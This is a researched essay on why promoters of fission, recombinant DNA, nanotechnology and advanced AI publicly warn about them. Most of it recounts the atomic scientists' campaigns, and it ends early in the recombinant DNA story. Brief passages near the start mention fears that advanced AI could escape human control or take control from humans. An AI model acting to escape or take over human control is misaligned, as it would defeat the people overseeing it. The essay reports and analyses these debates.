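# Why the loudest warnings about transformative technologies often come from their promoters

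## Who counts as a promoter, and what counts as a warning?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence (AI). Its *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported over 350 signatories. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

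In 2023, people selling AI put their names to warnings that it could cause human extinction, and they kept selling it. Companies usually have good reasons to keep quiet about how their products might hurt people, because fear puts off customers and brings in regulators. We expect a journalist or an injured customer to raise the danger, and the seller to answer that the product is safe. Axios' *AI's doom or boom* reports that Amodei, who had raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic by 2024, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%.

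Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compared the moment in AI to the years before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists were discussing among themselves what was coming. Before AI, physicists, molecular biologists and the first nanotechnology enthusiasts all raised famous alarms about work they were doing or urging others to do.

### Four technologies

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, when a neutron strikes it. Each split releases energy and more neutrons. In a large enough mass of uranium, those neutrons split further nuclei in a self-sustaining chain reaction. Engineers can run this reaction slowly in a power station or let it happen all at once in a bomb.

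Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the fragments. They then put the result into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. The bacterium they used most, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* traces the first worries to that fact. A colleague of the biochemist Paul Berg feared that tumour genes might get into the bacteria and then into laboratory workers.

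Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for making things with machines the size of molecules. In *Looking Forward*, the Foresight Institute, which promotes the idea, asks the reader to imagine an automated factory a million times smaller and running a million times faster. Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that made the idea famous, describes "replicating assemblers" that would build products and copies of themselves. Grey goo is an imagined accident in which such machines copy themselves out of control, consuming living matter to do so.

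Advanced AI means computer systems that companies train on vast amounts of data to write, program, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with every tool available to a person who works online. The fears are broadly that people will misuse such systems or that the systems will escape human control.

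### Promoters, insiders and outsiders

A promoter is a person or organisation that invents, builds, funds, sells or publicly advocates a technology. An insider warning is a public statement by a promoter, or by someone who works for one, that the technology could do grave harm. An outsider is anyone without a working or financial stake in the technology, such as a legislator, a resident, a journalist, a critic or a member of the public.

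The line between promoters and outsiders is a little blurry. Ted Lieu, a US congressman, signed the 2023 statement alongside the company heads, so it is both an insider's and an outsider's warning. Geoffrey Hinton signed as an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, but he had helped invent the methods behind modern AI and had spent ten years as one of Google's AI leaders. He was a promoter who no longer had a stake but still had the knowledge. Alan Turing is even harder to classify, because there was no AI industry to promote in 1951, when the British mathematician predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

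Promoters who warn also differ in what they know about the technology and what they can do about it. Inventors know it from their own lab work. Berg had published the method for joining DNA in 1972, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had cloned genes in bacteria by the summer of 1973. All three signed the 1974 letter that asked biologists to postpone certain experiments, so the people best placed to do those experiments were among those asking for the delay.

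An advocate need not have built anything. In 1986 Eric Drexler, who founded the Foresight Institute, had no assembler, only an account of what assemblers would do. That account included the worst case. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints his warning that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The promise and the threat came from the same person and rested on the same sort of evidence.

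A company head can act on a warning immediately, at least within their own company. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk, the owner of the AI developer xAI, quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, noted that Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Berkowitz also reported that Anthropic buys a great deal of data-centre capacity from Musk, so company heads who agree in public may also have business dealings with each other.

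Employees see systems before the public does, but they do not set policy and may have signed away the right to talk. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". Six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. Two years later, 1,171 employees of AI companies were willing to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the dangers of letting AI speed up its own development. Some signatories were senior leaders, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Others took their fears to the press, and more than two dozen sources spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

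Some warnings come from people who have resigned. Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years working on the stage of training in which models absorb most of their data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On leaving in September 2026, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* in The Times of Israel reported. Former employees like Coxon no longer work for a promoter, but people listen to them because they helped build the technology. Resigning frees them to speak, but they lose any say over what the company does next, and their knowledge of unreleased systems soon goes out of date.

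### What a warning can ask for

The 2023 statement did not ask for any particular measure. A "global priority" could mean a treaty, a research budget or a new agency, so people who otherwise disagreed could easily sign it. Its organisers said they wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts took the danger seriously. Most other well-known warnings come with one of four requests: build the technology before an enemy does, build it under rules, pause, or stop.

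**Build it before an enemy does.** In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about uranium, in a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard helped to draft. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) wrote that a chain reaction now looked almost certain and that very powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". One bomb, carried into a port by boat, might destroy the port and some of the surrounding land. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Einstein therefore suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to secure a supply of ore and to "speed up the experimental work" by finding money and industrial laboratories for it.

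The letter is both a warning and a promotion. The prospect of a ruined port is a reason to fear the bomb and also a reason to fund the research, so the alarm is hard to separate from the fundraising. The letter was private, so it is not strictly an insider warning, and the physicists' public campaign came after the war. Its case depended on the threat from Germany. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock* quotes Einstein as later saying that, without the belief that Germany might get the bomb, "I would have never lifted a finger".

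Amodei has made a similar case for AI in public. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that not building it either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Szilard's and Amodei's practical advice is also similar. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), Szilard and two fellow physicists first approached Einstein because they wanted to keep the Belgian Congo's uranium ore away from Germany. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips away from China, and argued in the January essay, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" in the years that matter most.

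**Build it under rules.** These warners accept that the work will continue but ask for conditions. In 1975, biologists recommended that recombinant DNA research resume under strict guidelines. Drexler's 1986 warning also fits loosely, because it described replicators as unstoppable "at least if we make no preparation". In September 2026, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of the most capable models and let the government block unsafe ones. Three months earlier, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree.

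Some warnings ask for a pause, and the 1974 letter made the most exact request. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until the hazards were better evaluated or could be contained. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories also proposed an advisory committee and an international meeting to work on the hazards. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The biologists got the temporary halt they requested, but the AI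 companies never agreed to one.

The statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, from October 2025, demands a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. The ban could end only with broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and with "strong public buy-in". Few company heads have gone this far, though the institute says the signatories included a handful of AI executives, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

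The word "pace", which dominated the AI debate in 2026, is hard to place among these. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research, so that governments and companies could use them later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the signatories were not calling for a stop or a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car. That puts the July statement closest to building under rules. Amodei's essay in September went further and asked for a slowdown, and Heck's message on the same day added the testing law and the ban on chip sales to China. One company was therefore making several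 kinds of request at once. This is common, so it is risky to sort warners by a single label.

| Technology | Who promoted it | Who warned | When | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Szilard, Enrico Fermi and other physicists | Einstein, with Szilard | August 1939 | Build it before Germany does |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg, Cohen, Boyer and other biologists | Berg and colleagues | July 1974 | Pause two types of experiment |
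| Molecular nanotechnology | Drexler, later the Foresight Institute | Drexler | 1986 | Prepare before building |
| Advanced AI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Heads of all three, with many academics | May 2023 | Make extinction risk a priority |
| Advanced AI | The same companies and Meta | 1,171 employees | July 2026 | Develop the means to slow down |
| Advanced AI | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Amodei, then Altman and Musk | September 2026 | Slow down |

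### Why a forecast of catastrophe is also a claim of power

Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone is also claiming that it could become very powerful. If AI can destroy humanity only by being very powerful, then the chance that it becomes very powerful must be at least as large as the chance that it destroys humanity. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% therefore accepts at least that much chance of an enormously capable technology. Amodei's view of the remaining cases pushes the figure far higher, because he said that if AI does not destroy us, "it'll go not just fine, it'll go really, really great". Together, the two outcomes leave almost no chance that AI will be only a moderately useful office product, which is the outcome an investor in Anthropic would have most reason to fear.

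Not all warnings make a technology sound this impressive. Berg and colleagues wrote of "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and admitted that they could not predict how the new molecules would behave. They feared an accident, which a badly planned experiment can cause even if it has no use. Warnings about harm that a technology is already doing make it sound even less impressive. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, included exploited labour and stolen data in a list of AI's harms for Popular Science in 2023, and a company can exploit workers and steal data even if its product is mediocre.

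Warning that a technology is dangerous also implies that it is powerful, so people dispute the motives behind such warnings. Baker called the 2023 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Hendrycks described it as a "coming out" for people who had long worried in private. Both readings fit the text, because either a frightened engineer or a cynical salesman could have signed it. Scott Rosenberg, an editor at Axios, observed that AI's optimists and doomsayers both assume it is enormously powerful, and that this belief puts their own work at the centre of the universe. When Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", Quartz wrote that the essay read as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement.

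People can serve their own interests and still be sincere, though, and at least one of the sharper critics allowed for this. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, wrote that the 2023 signatories were in effect saying "hold me back!" and called it a form of bluffing. He also told Popular Science in an email that most of them "mean well."

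## How did the physicists behind the atomic bomb come to lead the alarm about it?

In the autumn of 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Berlin, was walking through London. He was thinking about how Lord Rutherford, Britain's most eminent nuclear physicist, had dismissed the large-scale release of atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard thought it might be possible with an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, because such an element could sustain a chain reaction. He had recently read *The World Set Free*, a novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, so he had some idea that this might lead to weapons.

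Szilard was also worried about Germany. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled concluding as early as 1930 that something would go wrong there. So he patented the chain reaction and then tried to hide the patent, which described "neutron induced chain reactions to create explosions" (quoted in the BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb*). He offered it free to the British government, which could keep it secret. The War Office turned him down in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted a few months later. The Nuclear Weapon Archive counts this as the earliest case of nuclear arms control.

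For years Szilard could not find an element that would sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he learned that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium, and he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

### Asking for secrecy and for money

A uranium bomb would be possible only if each atom released spare neutrons when it split, and nobody had yet checked whether this happened. By Szilard's account, he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, to keep any such result secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When they went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but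 that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, Fermi's counterpart in Paris, proposing that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the neutrons were found. Meanwhile he looked for them himself. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium and, in one afternoon at Columbia on 3 March, detected the neutrons with his colleague Walter Zinn. He later said he knew then that the world was headed for trouble.

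The Columbia physicists sent their papers to a journal and asked the editor to hold them, but then Joliot published. Szilard still wanted to wait, reasoning that the French would cooperate once they realised that the Americans could read French results while withholding their own. Fermi thought this made no sense. The head of the physics department finally decided to publish everything, partly because Rabi, finding that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, had assumed that the secret was out. In fact, Szilard had told the physicist under a promise of secrecy. The voluntary silence needed every capable laboratory to join, and OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department account, blames its collapse mainly on Joliot's refusal to cooperate.

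With secrecy gone, Szilard turned to governments. In July he calculated that uranium combined with graphite might sustain a chain reaction, and he and the physicist Eugene Wigner began to worry about the Belgian Congo's uranium ore. They drove out to Long Island to find Albert Einstein, who had never heard of the idea but grasped it at once. They first planned to write to a Belgian minister. Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal, told Szilard to go straight to the President and offered to deliver the letter himself. Szilard was unsure how long a letter to a president should be, so he drafted a long version and a short one, and Einstein signed the long one.

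The physicists' warning about Germany got them a committee, which met on 21 October 1939. The Army's representative, a colonel, told them that a new weapon usually took two wars to prove itself, and that troops' morale won wars anyway. Wigner said that in that case perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget. The colonel told them they could have their $2,000 for graphite, and the committee later raised the promise to $6,000. A few days before the meeting, Szilard had asked Union Carbon and Carbide to lend him about the same amount of graphite, but its research director did not want to gamble with the stockholders' money. At this stage the commercial promise of atomic energy was not enough to raise funds, but fear of Germany was.

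The Einstein letter did not raise funds quickly. Between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, no American laboratory ran a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium. In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper explaining how to produce one with graphite, and Einstein told the White House that Szilard would publish it unless the government wanted it withheld. A year after begging Joliot not to publish, Szilard was using the threat of publication to get his research funded. The threat worked, and the committee met again and asked him to defer the paper. The $6,000 arrived, and in November Columbia had a $40,000 contract to develop the system. The Einstein letter therefore helped start the American programme that became the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the bomb, but only after much more pushing.

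### Dissent inside the project

Many of the physicists had joined the Manhattan Project mainly because they feared a German bomb, and by 1944 that fear was fading. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left that year. *Not just Oppenheimer* (Von Hippel, 2024) reports that American intelligence had concluded that Germany never had a serious bomb project. It also reports that Rotblat had heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say that the new purpose was to "subdue" the Soviet Union. Hardly anyone else stopped, and *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Richard Feynman, asked about this near the end of his life, said rather ruefully that in the race to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

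Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had helped to explain fission, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and went to Los Alamos. He was already thinking about the next war, and saw that there would be an arms race once the Soviet Union had the bomb too. In 1944 he raised this with Roosevelt and Winston Churchill. Bohr wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, and to offer openness about research and industry in exchange for a guarantee of common security. He suggested that scientists who knew each other across borders could make the first contacts. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill was furious and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined". That September the two leaders signed a memorandum rejecting the proposal.

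Szilard tried next, writing a memorandum in March 1945 which pointed out that enemy agents could destroy American cities without aircraft by smuggling in small bombs by sea and driving them inland by truck. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to get Szilard an appointment, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard instead met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

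In June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the German refugee James Franck and including Szilard, set out the case in full. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself through secrecy, because physicists everywhere knew the basic facts and the Russians had understood them since 1940. Nor could it corner the uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was almost sure to have some. The remaining option was to win the race by building more and better bombs, but a bigger stockpile would not protect anyone from a surprise attack, and a rival who felt outgunned might be tempted to strike first. They estimated that within ten years an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy the industry and most of the people in an area of 500 square miles. The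 only physical defence they could think of was to scatter America's cities and factories across the country.

Franck and his colleagues thought that safety would have to come from an international agreement, which would require trust. They expected the nuclear arms race to begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration that the bomb existed. If that demonstration was an unannounced attack on a Japanese city, they thought, few countries would believe an American offer to abolish the weapon. They proposed instead setting one off in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. They argued that anyone who thought an agreement was impossible should want to delay the race as long as they could, and therefore should not reveal the bomb at all, even in a demonstration. On either view, they concluded, it would be a mistake to bomb Japan early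 and without warning.

Their estimate that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start held up well, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Their case for a demonstration is harder to judge, because Stalin had started his own programme in 1943 with the help of spies. Von Hippel stresses that Stalin gave the programme top priority only after Hiroshima, but a successful explosion on a barren island might have had the same effect.

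Other physicists advised the opposite. The government put the question to a panel made up of Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. Within days they replied that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, had forwarded the report to Washington with a covering note. Byers thinks he wrote the note to weaken the report's effect.

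Szilard then started a petition. In the first version, dated 3 July, he called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked the President not to use them in the current phase of the war, according to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*. In a covering letter to colleagues at other sites, Szilard pointed out that ordinary Germans were widely condemned for failing to protest against the Nazis. In the milder final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published their surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard, a chief physicist, research assistants and a technician.

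Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. The Nuclear Museum notes in its introduction to the *Szilard Petition* that neither Truman nor his secretary of war saw it before Hiroshima. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, found two lists in the government's files that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. He suspects that officials used the lists to retaliate.

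### The campaign after Hiroshima

For six years the physicists had given these warnings only to presidents, ministers and each other, and the law forbade them to tell anyone else. After the bombings of August 1945 they could speak publicly, although the War Department asked them for the "greatest possible reserve". They kept fairly quiet for two months, until the department proposed a new law.

The May-Johnson bill, sent to Congress on 3 October, would have let the armed forces keep strong control of atomic research and set fines of up to $100,000 or prison for scientists who shared information. The House committee responsible for it held one day of hearings. Younger scientists from the project's laboratories went to Washington, took a small office and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists. Eugene Rabinowitch, the Franck Report's main drafter,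 became founding editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, found that the rank and file were mostly young, and that the men who already had influence with the government stayed out. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence even signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill.

The movement mainly argued that the United States could not keep the secret for long, that there was no defence against the bomb, and that the world therefore needed international control. William Higinbotham, the Federation's chairman, made these claims in a February 1946 letter to the advertising industry, which Melillo describes in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*. Scientists at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, had said much the same the previous November, adding that the control must have "teeth in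 it", as Inkstick reports. Some of them wanted a world government. In March 1946 the movement published *One World or None*, a one-dollar book by seventeen scientists, generals and commentators. TIME's review, *World War III Preview*, called it a "calm, hair-raising warning".

Much of the campaign appealed to fear. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the bomb, began an article in Collier's magazine in January 1946: "I write this to frighten you. I'm a frightened man, myself." In *Fallout*, a collection of essays, Boyer (1998), a historian of America's nuclear culture, shows that the organisers openly discussed using fear. The office manager of the Chicago group advised one speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background". A Chicago radio station described an atomic attack on the city so complete that nobody tried to bury the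 dead. Urey may well have been as frightened as he said, but the organisers also chose fear because they believed, as one Manhattan Project veteran put it, that only "the preaching of doom" would get people to act.

### What they won and what they lost

The scientists beat the May-Johnson bill within months. Groups from the League of Women Voters to the Farm Bureau backed them, the House committee had to hold another day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a bill putting atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the final law also created a committee to represent the armed forces and let the President order the commission to hand over weapons. The museum's historian counts the law as a success for the scientists, but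 Boyer says it only "created the appearance of civilian control".

The scientists also had a professional interest in the outcome. Military control would have restricted what they could publish and whom they could talk to, and the new commission later funded a system of national laboratories. This interest may help explain why they organised so fast against this bill in particular, though it does not make their fear of war insincere.

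The attempt to bring atomic energy under international control failed. In early 1946 a group advising the State Department produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Under its plan, countries would hand their fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, which let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews several explanations for the failure: rising Cold War tension, governments' unwillingness to give up sovereignty, too much secrecy, and manoeuvring in American politics. According to one study Hatz covers, the Soviets saw the plan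 as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

Melillo puts more of the blame on the scientists. In their 1946 radio campaign, which ran on programmes such as Bob Hope's, they told listeners to read the newspapers and form discussion groups, but never said what a citizen could do to bring about international control. They disagreed among themselves and could not raise the money for a pamphlet. This explains why they did not change American opinion much, but better publicity would not have reached Stalin. A few dozen articulate young physicists could make a difference in Congress, which had to pass the domestic law, but they could not lobby the Soviet government, whose consent the treaty needed. Franck and his colleagues had listed "mutual trust" as the first condition of any agreement, and by 1946 there was very little of it.

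### Which dangers people heard about

The campaign made one danger vivid, a future war in which atomic bombs fell on American cities. Life magazine printed drawings of a ruined New York, with the public library's stone lions above the rubble. The public came to picture the attack that Franck's group had feared, a "Pearl Harbor disaster, repeated in thousandfold magnification".

The people the bomb had already killed or sickened got less attention. One campaigner asked the pacifist A. J. Muste to tone down his criticism of the bombing of Japan because it was distracting people from the work of international control. Boyer argues that Hiroshima and Nagasaki became abstract warnings about what might happen to Americans, which made it harder to respond to what had happened to the Japanese. The government did more than the scientists to hide the facts. When the journalist Wilfred Burchett reported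 radiation sickness in Hiroshima in September 1945, American officials denied it, and the New York Times repeated their claim that such stories were Japanese propaganda.

The fallout from weapons tests became a public issue only in 1954, when the Bravo test in the Pacific spread radioactive dust over the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died, and many of Rongelap's children developed thyroid tumours. Von Hippel writes that the United States hushed up what had happened to the islanders, but it could not hide the sick fishermen in a Japanese port. Scientists then did lead the alarm. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies gathered 11,000 scientists' signatures against testing in the atmosphere, and the great powers banned it in 1963. So the atomic scientists of 1946 had not permanently determined what people worried about, although the public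 took eight years from the first Pacific tests that summer to notice the fallout.

The physicists' warnings hardly mentioned uranium workers or reactor accidents. The Franck Report treats uranium mines as places where inspectors could measure how much ore came out, and reactors as places to make explosives. It discusses neither the miners' health nor what might happen if a reactor failed. That omission is understandable in a paper on war policy from June 1945, but the claims that the movement carried to the public were also about war policy, and a listener could accept all of them without thinking about the people who mined the uranium.

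Promises of peaceful atomic power often came from the same people who raised the alarm. Franck and his colleagues told the government that the money spent on the bomb could become a "boon" to the peacetime economy, through power stations and radioactive materials for industry. The Oak Ridge scientists said atomic power could make life "immensely better" or destroy it entirely. In his letter, Higinbotham looked forward to the "great peaceful potentialities" of the atom in medicine and industry. These benefits were part of the scientists' case for control, since nobody could enjoy them during an arms race.

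Officials soon used the promise to calm people instead. Truman said that atomic energy might prove more revolutionary than the wheel. Lilienthal toured high-school graduations as "Mr. Atom". In 1948 the commission and its main contractors for nuclear power, General Electric and Westinghouse, put on a month-long exhibition in Central Park. Collier's, which had printed Urey's confession of fear, ran a picture in 1947 of a former paraplegic walking out of a mushroom cloud, with his empty wheelchair behind him. In a 1948 Gallup poll, 61% of college-educated Americans expected atomic energy to do more good than harm in the long run.

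### Whether people believed the scientists

In the months after Hiroshima, the press treated physicists with near reverence. Cartoonists drew them as giants, and Boyer notes that even the remarks of graduate students from the project got respectful attention. Readers' letters were more mixed, with headlines such as "Science a Menace". People seem to have accepted that the bomb was as terrible as its makers said, but they were far less willing to accept the remedy the scientists proposed. In an October 1945 poll quoted by Melillo, 85% approved of using the bomb on Japan, and only 17% wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the new United Nations Security Council. The poll came before most of the scientists' campaign, so it shows how much opinion they had to change but not how well they succeeded.

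After Oppenheimer told Truman in October 1945 that he felt he had blood on his hands, the President described him as a "cry-baby scientist". Other critics complained that physicists had no special knowledge of politics and should keep to established scientific fact. Franck's group had anticipated this objection, and wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They said they spoke up because they knew of a grave danger that almost nobody else knew about.

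The complaint is fair about one of the movement's three claims, the call for international control, which was a political proposal. The other two claims, that other countries could work out how to build a bomb and that there was no defence against one, were largely technical, and the physicists were right about both. International control does not follow from them. A person who accepted both could just as well conclude that the United States should build as many bombs as possible before its rivals did.

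In January 1950, a few months after the Soviet test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. Boyer argues that the scientists' own campaign helped to cause this, because frightened people wanted a bigger weapon. Bohr had wanted a more hopeful message, and Lilienthal had warned in 1947 that fear was "an unreliable ally". Rabinowitch came to agree. He wrote in the *Bulletin* in 1951 that the scientists had taught the public how terrible the bomb was but not that diplomacy was the way out, and that they had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

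It is hard to say how much of the blame the campaign deserves. The Soviet test, the arrest of spies and the Korean War would have frightened Americans even if Urey had written nothing, and Boyer grants that Soviet policy and anti-Communist hysteria did much of the damage. He also aimed the essay at the anti-nuclear speakers of the 1980s, whose movement he had joined but whose methods made him uneasy. Still, Rabinowitch's verdict carries some weight, because he had helped run the earlier campaign and had every reason to think well of it.

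By then the scientists had a different credibility problem. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to giving the Soviets the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The scientists had said for years that there was no secret to keep, and some officials now suspected that they had been giving it away. Von Hippel reports that the FBI put those who favoured arms control agreements under heavy surveillance. Even before Fuchs confessed, security officials had been making it harder for politically active scientists to get the clearances they needed for work. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon's committee on the 1946 law, of associating with spies. It never proved anything, but Drueding found that the suspicion followed him for the rest of his career. The movement began policing itself, instructing members in memos to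 distinguish their political opinions from scientific facts, and by 1950 it was nearly over.

Oppenheimer had never been part of the younger scientists' movement. He had advised using the bomb and supported the May-Johnson bill, and he spent five years after the war as the government's leading adviser on nuclear weapons. Then he recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. In 1954, after a security hearing, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body those scientists had fought to create, revoked his clearance.

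## What happened when molecular biologists halted their own experiments?

On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Paul Berg at Stanford to object to an experiment. Berg's laboratory planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 was already a sensitive subject because manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and researchers had later found the virus in some lots (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

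Berg wanted to know how genes work in mammalian cells. Viruses carry their own DNA into cells, so he hoped to splice a bacterial gene into the virus SV40, which would carry it in. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who had joined him six months earlier, planned to do the reverse and put SV40 genes into the bacterium *E. coli*. She would attach the genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, so that the bacteria would make as many copies as she needed. She described the plan at a summer course that Pollack was teaching.

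Pollack feared that "a bug that grows in your gut" could spread tumour genes among people. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". He and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* arguing that scientists should give up part of their right to follow their curiosity wherever it led. The draft covered cloning, gene therapy and test-tube fertilisation as well as bacteria. They never sent it because they were afraid that James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA and was now their director, would retaliate (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

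Mertz worried instead about how genetic engineering might be misused. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she had taken a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how governments and doctors might misuse the power to alter human genes. She thought the cancer risk was hypothetical, but the argument with Pollack revived her feeling that "we shouldn't go around developing genetic engineering". She told Berg that she would not continue the project.

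Berg at first dismissed Pollack's objection. He then asked other scientists what they thought, and that autumn he postponed the *E. coli* part of the work. People remember Berg for raising the alarm about his own research, which he did only after Pollack, who was from outside his laboratory, had raised it with him.

### How the technique became easy

Berg went ahead with the other half of the plan, and in 1972 his group spliced bacterial genes into SV40. The method was laborious and needed several purified enzymes, so few laboratories could have copied it.

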